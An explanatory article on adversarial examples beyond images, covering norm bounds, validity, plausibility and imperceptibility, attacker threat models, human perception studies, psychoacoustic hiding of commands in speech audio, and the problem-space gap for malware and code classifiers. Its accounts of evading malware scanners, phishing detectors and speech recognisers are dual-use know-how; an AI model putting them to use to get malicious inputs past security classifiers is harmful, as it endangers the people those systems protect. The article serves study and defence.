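# Plausibility and imperceptibility as constraints on adversarial examples outside images

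## What an adversarial example is, and what changes outside images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err, whether the model recognises objects in photographs, filters email, scans phone apps for malicious code or scores loan applications. In the best-known case, an attacker alters the colour values of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a model that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Nobody can alter a sentence, a computer program or a bank record in quite that way, because these consist of separate symbols and have to obey rules. Researchers who work on them have therefore had to ask what an altered input must preserve, a question they could mostly skip with photographs.

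In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the broad definition just given, which depends on the designer's intention. They noted that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also defines an adversarial example as a modified sample. A spam picture that a spammer makes from scratch counts only under the broad definition.

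### Classifiers, gradients and perturbations

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels, such as "spam" and "legitimate". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until it correctly labels most of a large collection of examples. Because the classifier computes with numbers, each input first has to be turned into a list of numbers, called its feature vector.

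A toy spam filter might use two features, how often a message contains the word "prize" and how often it contains "meeting". A message that contains "prize" three times and "meeting" once has the feature vector (3, 1). The trained filter scores a message by doubling the first feature and subtracting the second, and sends anything above 3 to the spam folder. This message scores 5, so it goes to spam. On a graph with one feature on each axis, the points that score exactly 3 form a straight line called the decision boundary. A message changes label when it crosses this line.

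The gradient lists, for each feature, how fast the score rises as that feature increases. Here it is (2, −1), because each extra "prize" adds 2 to the score and each extra "meeting" subtracts 1. A neural network computes its score in a far more complicated way, from many thousands of features, and its gradient differs from one input to another. Calculating the gradient still takes little computation, and it shows which small changes would move the score most.

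A perturbation, written δ, is a change that someone makes to a feature vector. If δ is (−0.7, +0.7), the vector moves from (3, 1) to (2.3, 1.7), the score drops to 2.9, and the point crosses the boundary. The attack works arithmetically, but no email can contain a word 2.3 times. The nearest whole numbers, two of each word, would also get past the filter, but someone would still have to write a message with those counts that advertises the prize.

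Filters of roughly this kind were the first targets. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could fool linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy filter does. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. The changes did little harm to the email's readability, so the concern with keeping an altered object usable is older than the research on images that later drew most of the attention.

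### The image case

People were surprised by how small a change could fool an image classifier. Such a classifier can use the brightness values of the pixels directly as its feature vector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to those values that would make a deep neural network, a model with many layers of computation, give a wrong label of their choosing. In one figure, the network labels a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes a viewer can hardly see. The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They coined the term "adversarial examples". According to NIST, Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar gradient-based method in the same year.

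Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause them if the input has many dimensions. If a linear score has *n* features, with weights of average size *m*, and every feature moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With ε = 0.004 and *m* = 0.01, three features shift the score by a negligible 0.00012. A colour photograph with 150,000 pixel values shifts it by 6, even though no single value has changed by more than 0.004.

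They then argued that neural networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. In their demonstration, changing each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that researchers still struggle to fully understand why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved. Theoretical work on this vulnerability continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

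### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a measure, and the usual one is an L*p* norm, which condenses a whole perturbation into one number. Imagine an image of three grey pixels with values (100, 150, 200), which someone changes to (103, 150, 196). The perturbation δ is (3, 0, −4). Its size depends on the norm:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
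| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 4 |

For *p* of 1 or more the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and L∞ is what the formula approaches as *p* grows without limit. L0 is a count that goes by the same name out of convenience. The choice matters. A tight L0 limit lets an attacker turn a few pixels from black to white, while a tight L∞ limit lets the attacker touch every pixel, each by a hair. Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2; Goodfellow and colleagues used L∞.

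A norm bound is an upper limit on this number, and it makes the narrow definition of an adversarial example exact. Given a classifier *f* and an input *x* with true label *y*, an altered input *x*′ is an adversarial example if $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$. A typical rule for images lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the three-pixel perturbation above would satisfy this rule. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed rules of this form.

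### What images give for free

The formula has no terms for pictures, people or meaning. For images, this did not seem to matter, because a numerical limit appeared to meet three separate requirements.

One constraint is that the altered input should be something that can exist. For images, practically the only rule is that pixel values stay between 0 and 255. Any grid of whole numbers in that range is an image that a screen can display, even if it shows only noise. If an attack computes a pixel value of 103.4, rounding it to 103 barely weakens the attack.

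The correct label must stay the same when the input is changed, or the classifier makes no mistake by changing its answer. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat when each pixel is a few steps brighter or darker. If the change must also go unnoticed, it has to be too faint to see. Gilmer and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of norm bounds, accepted that a small enough perturbation gives an image nobody can tell from the original.

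Since one small ε appeared to achieve all three, researchers had little reason to say which of them they wanted, though their justifications sometimes revealed the choice. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each pixel in effect records "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty. This justification concerns whether the digit keeps its label, not whether anyone would notice the change.

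### A sentence, a function and a loan record

A language model represents each word by a vector, called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get nearby vectors. Adding 0.01 to one coordinate of the vector for "summer" gives a point that matches no word, so an attacker has to switch to another real word, and a close neighbour may well be "winter". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, made this substitution in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show how changing one word can change a line's meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that replacing every word with a near neighbour, without regard to syntax, also produces text that looks odd to a reader. They added that every change to text is perceptible.

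In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body, on a dozen lines of Java that sort a list of numbers in ascending order. The model predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability. The models they studied can represent a variable's name as a "one-hot" vector, a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of that name in the vocabulary. If the 1 is lowered to 0.9 and one of the zeros is raised to 0.1, the vector no longer names any variable, so no program text corresponds to it. Even a tiny edit to the actual text can break the program or change what it does. Deleting one bracket stops the function from compiling, while changing one "greater than" sign to "less than" leaves a function that compiles but sorts in descending order.

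Although the loan record already consists of numbers and categories, a small change can make it inconsistent or change the correct decision. Suppose the applicant is employed, with a mortgage of 90,000 euros, card debt of 2,000 and total debt of 92,000. Lowering only the total by one euro makes the record inconsistent. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" has an L0 norm of 1, the smallest possible for any change, but it makes the applicant a worse risk, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) observed of the same edit in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. A model that then rejects the loan would be right to do so.

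Some fields in a table do behave much like pixels. Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe a fraud detector that errs when a transaction goes from 100 euros to 101, and a payment of 101 euros is as ordinary as one of 100. But this change is the same size as the one-euro change to the total debt. The two differ in what their columns mean, so no value of ε allows the first and excludes the second.

### Valid, plausible and imperceptible

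All these cases involve two spaces. The problem space is the set of real objects of a kind, such as all Java functions or all loan records that a bank could hold. The feature space is the set of numerical vectors on which the model computes. A function φ, called the feature mapping, maps each object to its vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) compares the two spaces to describe attacks on software, where it is usually far from clear how to get from a vector back to an object. When a classifier takes in an image pixel by pixel, the two spaces nearly coincide, so a researcher can work on the vector and ignore the distinction.

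When a single norm bound no longer covers all the requirements on an adversarial example, each requirement needs its own name. The terminology varies a good deal between subfields.

| Property | The test | Needs the original? | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The object can exist and work: it parses, compiles or satisfies the rules of its domain | No | "feasible" (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
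| Plausible | A person who inspects the object alone takes it for a genuine one of its kind | No | "non-suspicious" (Gilmer and colleagues), "inconspicuous" (Pierazzi and colleagues) |
| Imperceptible | A person who compares the object with the original cannot notice the change | Yes | "indistinguishable" (Gilmer and colleagues) |

The third column matters most for what follows. Imperceptibility is a relation between an altered object and its original, while plausibility is a property of the altered object alone. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is a plausible line of verse, but anyone who compares it with the original will see the difference. In the formal scheme of Pierazzi and colleagues, a test of plausibility therefore takes one object as input. A test of preserved semantics takes two, because it checks whether the altered object keeps the meaning or function of the original.

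In practice, the person inspecting an input often has no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues describe guards at an entrance where cameras look for banned people. The guards do not know everyone's face, so a banned person in disguise has to look like some real person with an uncovered face, but the disguise can differ from their own face by any amount.

An object can be plausible without following all the rules, or follow them all without being plausible. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the sense of the line, but Morris and colleagues give it as an example of a change that could arouse suspicion, since Shakespeare never used "gonna". In a text message between friends, nobody would notice the word. Plausibility therefore depends on where the object appears and who reads it, whereas a compiler accepts or rejects a program regardless of either.

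If an original looks genuine, an imperceptible change leaves it looking genuine, so imperceptibility implies plausibility. It does not imply validity, because a stray invisible character can stop a program from compiling. An altered object can also look genuine while differing visibly from the original, so an attacker who needs only plausibility has far more options than one who must leave no visible trace.

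Some authors use "imperceptibility" to cover plausibility as well. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) counts consistency with the statistics of the whole dataset as a critical part of imperceptibility. By that standard, records generated with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, visibly strayed from the distribution of Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Because this standard compares records with the whole dataset, it is closer to plausibility than to a viewer's comparison of two photographs.

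## What imperceptibility was meant to ensure

Papers on adversarial images often describe an attack as dangerous because people cannot see it. This assumes that someone would look at the input and step in if it looked wrong. Gilmer and colleagues examined real and proposed attacks on machine-learning systems to find out who that person would be. In many cases there is no such person. In others, the person has never seen the original or is on the attacker's side. They concluded that the right constraint on an adversarial example depends on what the attacker needs it to do.

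### Five sets of rules

They treat an attack as a game whose rules should come from a real system. Sometimes the attacker has to work with a particular input, such as one film. Sometimes the attacker can start from anything, or make something up. The games also differ in what the finished input has to be like, and this gives five sets of rules:

| Rule set | Starting point | What the finished input must satisfy | Scenario | Human observer |
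|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Supplied | A person cannot tell it from the starting point | None found | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Supplied | It keeps its content | Pirated boxing match | Accomplice |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It seems real to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant | Victim |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | Spam | Victim |
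| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Nothing | Stolen phone | Absent |

In the boxing scenario, someone streams a pay-per-view match without permission while the platform's software compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate cannot swap the match for another, but can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, as pirates already do. Viewers notice these changes but tolerate them because they are watching for free. The same rules cover a nastier case, in which someone posts compromising pictures of a particular person and wants to get them past an automatic filter. The pictures must still clearly show that person, but the people who come across them are neither helping the poster nor policing the platform.

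The voice assistant is different because a listener could stop the attack. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, and a device in the home obeys it, perhaps by making a purchase. The sound must not make the owner suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario assumes the owner is in the room and listening, and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who didn't mind the device answering aloud would have little reason to disguise the command.

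A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. The recipient is the victim, but is meant to notice what the message says. Similarly, an attacker can write any malicious software that does its job on the victim's computer, and it usually doesn't need a human reader. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has the most freedom, because nobody else is there to see what the thief holds in front of the camera.

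Only the first set of rules requires imperceptibility. A non-suspicious input only has to be plausible, and the last two sets do not require even plausibility.

### The missing scenario

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. A less noticeable change can help, since it may give the attacker deniability or let the attack work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input.

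They also checked the examples that papers on defences used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone who wants to cause a crash this way could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every classifier. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

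Another example was a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. The driver does have a reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police pull the car over. But a misreading would guarantee that someone reviewed the photograph, and that person could read the plate. An altered cheque has the same weakness, because a bank teller who looks at the image will see the amount actually written.

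This search dates from 2018. Later attacks on text that use different character codes to produce the same visible letters may supply the missing case. Researchers still dispute whether imperceptibility makes sense as a requirement for attacks that change the wording.

The usual rules also leave out an attacker who changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works against every defence they surveyed, because all of these models made some errors on ordinary inputs. Many of the defences increased those errors. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to 10%, this attacker needs 10 attempts on average instead of 20.

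### Distance is not visibility

Even if an attack did have to be invisible, a norm bound would describe this requirement badly. A bound tight enough to exclude every visible change also excludes many changes that people would never notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole image sideways by one pixel. If the image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, changing each value by the maximum of 255, yet a viewer sees the same stripes.

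Raising the limit to allow such shifts doesn't solve the problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that all lie at the same L2 distance from one photograph. Some look almost identical to it, and others look badly damaged. The paper also points out that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for differences, neither of which a distance between two images can measure.

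In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the norms directly. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and asked them to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged changes by some L*p* norm, every barely visible change to the same photograph would have about the same value of that norm.

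The results were far from that. For the panda, one change altered all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels, and people typically noticed it when the L1 norm reached 8,928, or 31 steps on each of the 288 values. Another change followed the direction of the fast gradient sign method, which spreads small alterations over the whole picture. People typically noticed it only at an L1 norm of 1,068,581, about 120 times as large.

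Perhaps another value of *p* would do better. To rule this out, Sen and colleagues compared changes that moved the same number of colour values, *s*, by the same amount, *a*. The norm of such a change is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a \cdot s^{1/p}$$

so if two changes have the same *s*, any norm with *p* above 0 predicts that people will notice them at the same *a*. On the cat picture, two changes each altered 288 red values. When these were scattered at random, the median participant noticed at *a* = 62. When they were around the cat's eyes, it took only 37. People look at eyes, and the formula has no way of knowing where the eyes are.

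The L3 norm came closest to human judgement of the measures in the study, but it did not fit well, and attack papers rarely use it. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, all highly cited, measured attacks with pixel norms. About half did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests imperceptibility, not plausibility, because participants saw the original first.

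Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, likewise found that L*p* norms do not correlate with human judgement, and used people's ratings to assess fifteen possible replacements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports better results with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds internally to two images. Across several kinds of attack, it correlated well with how easily people spotted the changes. Sen and colleagues had found that a network-based measure did not fit their data, but they were testing for a fixed threshold of visibility, which is a stricter test than correlation. As Gilmer and colleagues noted, it is also awkward to use a neural network as the measure when the purpose is to find out how easily neural networks go wrong.

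### The case for norm bounds

Goodfellow and colleagues adopted norm bounds in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, according to Gilmer and colleagues, whose co-authors include Goodfellow. Small changes don't alter an image's correct label, so a researcher can test a model on any number of new images without asking people to label them. If the test instead allowed "all images that still show this person", people would have to check whether each image qualified.

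Norm bounds are also precise, so two laboratories that use the same images, norm and ε set their models the same task and can compare results. Gilmer and colleagues take the large number of papers as evidence that quantifiable rules make follow-up work easier. The original discovery had nothing to do with security and was interesting whether or not attackers could exploit it. Goodfellow added a note that research on small perturbations is useful basic research and may help security later. The paper as a whole suggests presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning.

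Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 they had not. Gilmer and colleagues examined the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which Madry and colleagues had designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues then allowed arbitrary changes to the background but none to the digit or a narrow margin around it. People could still read every digit, but the defence failed every time. Even drawing a line across the image in a random direction typically caused an error within six attempts.

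Precise rules did not make the results reliable either. Computing a model's exact robustness within a norm bound is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Researchers instead attack the model and report how often its output stays correct, which means a weak attack can make a poor defence look strong. Later work overturned the reported robustness of 18 defences.

### What real attackers do

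Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of actual attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that have been around for decades.

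They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, and by that measure the winning team did much better, but its attack might have cost more if the teams had been paid for their time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

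The phishing sample contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude any page misclassified with high confidence. Successful attackers also don't report their attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the evidence in their presentation, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Other reviews found similar problems with supposedly real cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) draws mainly on the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of the cases it criticises, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

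The evidence from 2025 is more mixed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* examines detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, using 451,000 real phishing sites. Some attackers used simple methods, such as leaving out the logo, and others imitated harmless logos. But the study also lists direct attacks on the models' processing steps, which suggests that some criminals consider how a detector works.

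Researchers draw different lessons from this for testing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that watch network traffic for intruders. An outsider normally cannot access such a model's gradients or query it freely, so the paper argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese, rather than new incident data, for the statement that no real intruder is known to have used gradients.

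*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients anyway. It accepts that a real adversary might try random changes and keep the best ones, but assumes the attack would otherwise be much the same. That is a reasonable defence of gradients as a research tool, because they quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by guessing. It does not justify a norm bound, because how an attacker searches for a change is separate from which changes the attacker can feasibly make. The phishing pages that resembled nothing in the training data, for example, were not small perturbations of anything.

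### Sound, the nearest relative of images

The image standard transfers most easily to audio. A digital recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second in typical speech-recognition experiments, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. As with pixels, an attacker can change every number slightly and still have a valid recording.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, openly followed the convention for images. They altered recordings of speech so that DeepSpeech, a system that turns speech into text, would write down a completely different sentence. They tried ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time. To measure the change they compared its loudest point with the loudest point of the original, in decibels:

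$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation by its L∞ norm, adjusted for the loudness of the recording. If the original peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the result is −31 dB, which was also the average in their experiment. They likened this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They conceded that the measure might not be perfect, but expected any sufficiently small perturbation to be inaudible.

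It was less clear how small a distortion had to be to go unnoticed. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), earlier attacks allowed an L∞ distortion of between 100 and 400, while 500 is already "fairly perceptible". A fixed limit doesn't account for the rest of the recording. A faint hiss that nobody hears under a loud passage can be obvious in a pause.

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 to decide where a perturbation could go.

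Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did much the same with a different speech recogniser. They divided the recording *x* into short overlapping stretches and calculated a masking threshold θ for each frequency *k* in each stretch. The perturbation's power *p* should stay below it:

$$\bar{p}_\delta(k) \le \theta_x(k)$$

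Unlike ε, this limit comes from the recording and varies with frequency and over time. A perturbation can be large by any norm and still satisfy it.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, discarded three who failed control questions, and gave each of them one of three listening tests. For comparison they also made clips by Carlini and Wagner's method:

| Test | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masking threshold |
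|---|---|---|---|
| Hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picks the original over the altered clip | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Judges the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The single-clip test is close to a test of plausibility, and in it listeners did not find the masked clips significantly noisier than the originals. The other tests measure imperceptibility, and the masked clips did not quite pass them, because listeners who could compare the two versions still identified the original more often than chance.

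Schönherr and colleagues found a similar difference. Twenty-two people wrote down what they heard, and got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered clips. Nobody made out the hidden command. When 30 listeners rated sound quality and could compare the clips directly, they preferred altered clips that used the hearing thresholds to those that did not, but rated the original higher still, except when the original was a recording of birds. Schönherr and colleagues remark that the victim of a real attack would not have the original for comparison.

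Masking does not always work so well. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean, but only 36% of the masked adversarial clips. Listeners could still transcribe the altered speech correctly, so the clips kept their meaning even though many no longer sounded clean.

Researchers would like to replace listening tests with a formula, but so far the formulas match listeners' judgments poorly. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, asked 200 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of original and altered music clips sounded. They then compared the listeners' ranking of the pairs with the rankings from common audio measures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The signal-to-noise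 ratio scored 0.18 and the best existing measure 0.35. On a second test, in which people chose the more similar of two altered clips, that measure scored 0.44 and a model trained by Liu and colleagues scored 0.65. The alterations, which included added noise and changes of pitch and speed, simulated attacks and were not produced by attacking a particular model, so the scores are better evidence about the measures than about how audible real attacks are.

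Defenders can also use the limits of hearing. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a speech recogniser designed to make any successful perturbation audible to people, and listening tests confirmed that it did. This defence can help without stopping every attack, but only if a person is listening to the audio.

All of the masked clips in the table went straight into the recogniser as files. When Qin and colleagues added simulated room echoes, none of those clips worked. They then made versions that survived the echoes about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, against 6% for clean recordings in the same test. Even these versions had not been played through a real loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. An attacker who wants to reach a voice assistant across a living room therefore has to make the attack much easier to hear. Gilmer and colleagues had asked whether that would matter,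 since the owner might find a brief unintelligible noise no more suspicious than a slightly distorted advertisement. They thought this would depend on where the device was.

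## Why a feature vector cannot simply be turned back into an object

An attack on an image or a recording can change the numbers directly, because almost any new set of numbers is still a valid image or recording. With a program or a web page, the numbers that reach the classifier only describe the object. An attacker can calculate a description that would get past the classifier without knowing which object fits it, or whether any does. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi and colleagues built a formal framework around it that sets out what a real altered object must satisfy and how attacks on feature vectors relate to attacks with real objects.

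### From the vector back to the object

The feature mapping φ gives every object a vector. To reverse it, an attacker would need exactly one object for every vector. In the toy spam filter that counts "prize" and "meeting", every message with three uses of "prize" and one of "meeting" has the vector (3, 1), whatever else it contains. The vector therefore does not identify a message, which means φ is not injective. The mapping is also not surjective, because some vectors, such as (2.3, 1.7), do not belong to any message.

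When several messages share a feature vector, any of them will do if the attacker can find one. A vector that matches no object is a bigger obstacle. *Tarallo* (2025) deals with detectors that judge a program by the sequence of calls it makes to system functions, and some sequences do not belong to any program that would run.

An attacker does not always need to reverse φ, however. Suppose one feature is the average brightness of two pixels with the values 100 and 150. The average is 125, and nobody could recover the pixels from it, because 120 and 130 have the same average. But raising either pixel by 1 raises the average by 0.5. If the classifier's score rises by 4 for each unit of this feature, it rises by 2 for each unit of either pixel. This mapping is not invertible, but it is differentiable, which means that small changes to the object change the features at a definite rate. With many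 pixels and many features, the same calculation is

$$\nabla_z f(\varphi(z)) = J_\varphi(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f(x), \qquad x = \varphi(z)$$

Here *z* is the image, *x* its feature vector and *f* the score. The matrix *J* lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel. The attacker gets a gradient for the pixels without having to find the image that belongs to a given vector.

Pierazzi and colleagues put images and audio in this group. They treat the numbers a deep network computes internally as features, and many different images can produce the same numbers. If the pixel values are treated as the features instead, φ does almost nothing and is easy to reverse. The choice makes little practical difference, because in both cases the gradient reaches the pixels, which make up the image.

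For most software, the mapping from program to features can be neither differentiated nor inverted. The features of a malware detector typically record whether a program contains some element, how often, or where in its structure. A program either makes a certain call or does not, so there is no intermediate state at which to measure a rate of change. Feature extraction also tends to discard information, as *REPLICANT* (2026) notes about detectors whose features come from real programs. The attacker may still have a gradient that shows which features are worth changing, but it doesn't show how to edit the program to change them. The attacker has to try real edits and look for one that produces features close to the vector they want.

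Text resembles software in one respect, although Pierazzi and colleagues list its mapping as differentiable. They do so because a language model turns each word into an embedding, and the gradient reaches that embedding. But the gradient does not reach the word itself, and a shifted embedding usually matches no word, so the attacker still has to pick a real one from a dictionary.

### From the object to the vector

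Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) pointed out in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* that the forward direction is also hard, even though anyone who has φ can compute the vector of any object. They studied classifiers that identify programmers from their coding style. An attacker who wants to change one feature of a program cannot easily tell in advance which other features an edit will affect. They called the difficulty in both directions the "problem-feature space dilemma" and criticized earlier research for often assuming that an attacker could change features almost at will.

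Quiring (2021), in the doctoral thesis *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, worked through a six-line C program that prints the numbers from 0 to 9. The program declares its counter inside the statement that opens the loop. One feature records this habit, and the attacker wants to lower it from 1 to 0. The obvious edit is to declare the counter on a line of its own just before the loop. It does lower the feature to 0, but altogether 17 of the program's 289 features change. The counter's name now appears five times instead of four, for example, and the average depth of the word "int" in the program's syntax tree falls from 4.5 to 4. (A syntax tree is a diagram of which parts of a program contain which others.)

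That is a mild case, because Quiring used plain counts. Such classifiers commonly rescale the counts, so changing one affects others. Some edits also require further edits to keep the program working. For example, renaming a function means renaming it everywhere the program calls it. The same kind of edit can even have different effects within one file. Rewriting a loop changes different features depending on the loop's contents and the surrounding code.

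The programming language also limits which feature values are possible. In C++, a function call has to sit inside a function or method, so a feature that measures the call's depth in the syntax tree can never be 1. An attacker who does arithmetic on feature vectors may easily produce that value without noticing.

Quiring argues that most fields where security matters have these problems. In text, adding or changing one word may require changes to the rest of the sentence to keep it grammatical.

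### A scanner with four features

An invented example shows how these difficulties can defeat an attack. A scanner checks whether a program sends text messages, displays a calendar, reads stored files and connects to the internet, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies these values by the weights 2, −3, 1 and 1.5, respectively, and adds the results. It lets a program through only if the total is below 0.

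The attacker has a program that sends text messages and does nothing else on the list. Its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its score is 2. Calendar access is the only feature with a negative weight, so the attacker would like to add it alone. But the only real calendar component they can get also reads stored files and connects to the internet.

| | Feature vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
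| Original program | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Vector the attacker wants | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 − 3 | −1 |
| Program with the real component | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 − 3 + 1 + 1.5 | 1.5 |

On paper the attack works. With the real program it fails, because the extra features push the score back above 0.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe the paper version as a feature-space attack. Let *t* be the label that the attacker wants, and let *hᵢ*(*x*) be the classifier's score for label *i*. They define

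$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

which is negative when *t* scores higher than every other label. With only two labels, the scanner's single score can play this part. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \models \Omega} f_t(x + \delta)$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and Ω stands for the feature-space constraints, which are limits on the vector itself. In the example, Ω requires every feature to stay 0 or 1 and lets the attacker add features but not remove them. The best perturbation is then δ* = (0, 1, 0, 0).

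Ω can be a norm bound or a separate upper and lower limit for each feature. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also allows rules that connect features, such as a limit on the sum of two features or on the ratio between them. Such rules can require that an applicant's total debt equal the sum of the separate debts, which no norm bound can do. Ω still cannot express a requirement about something the vector leaves out.

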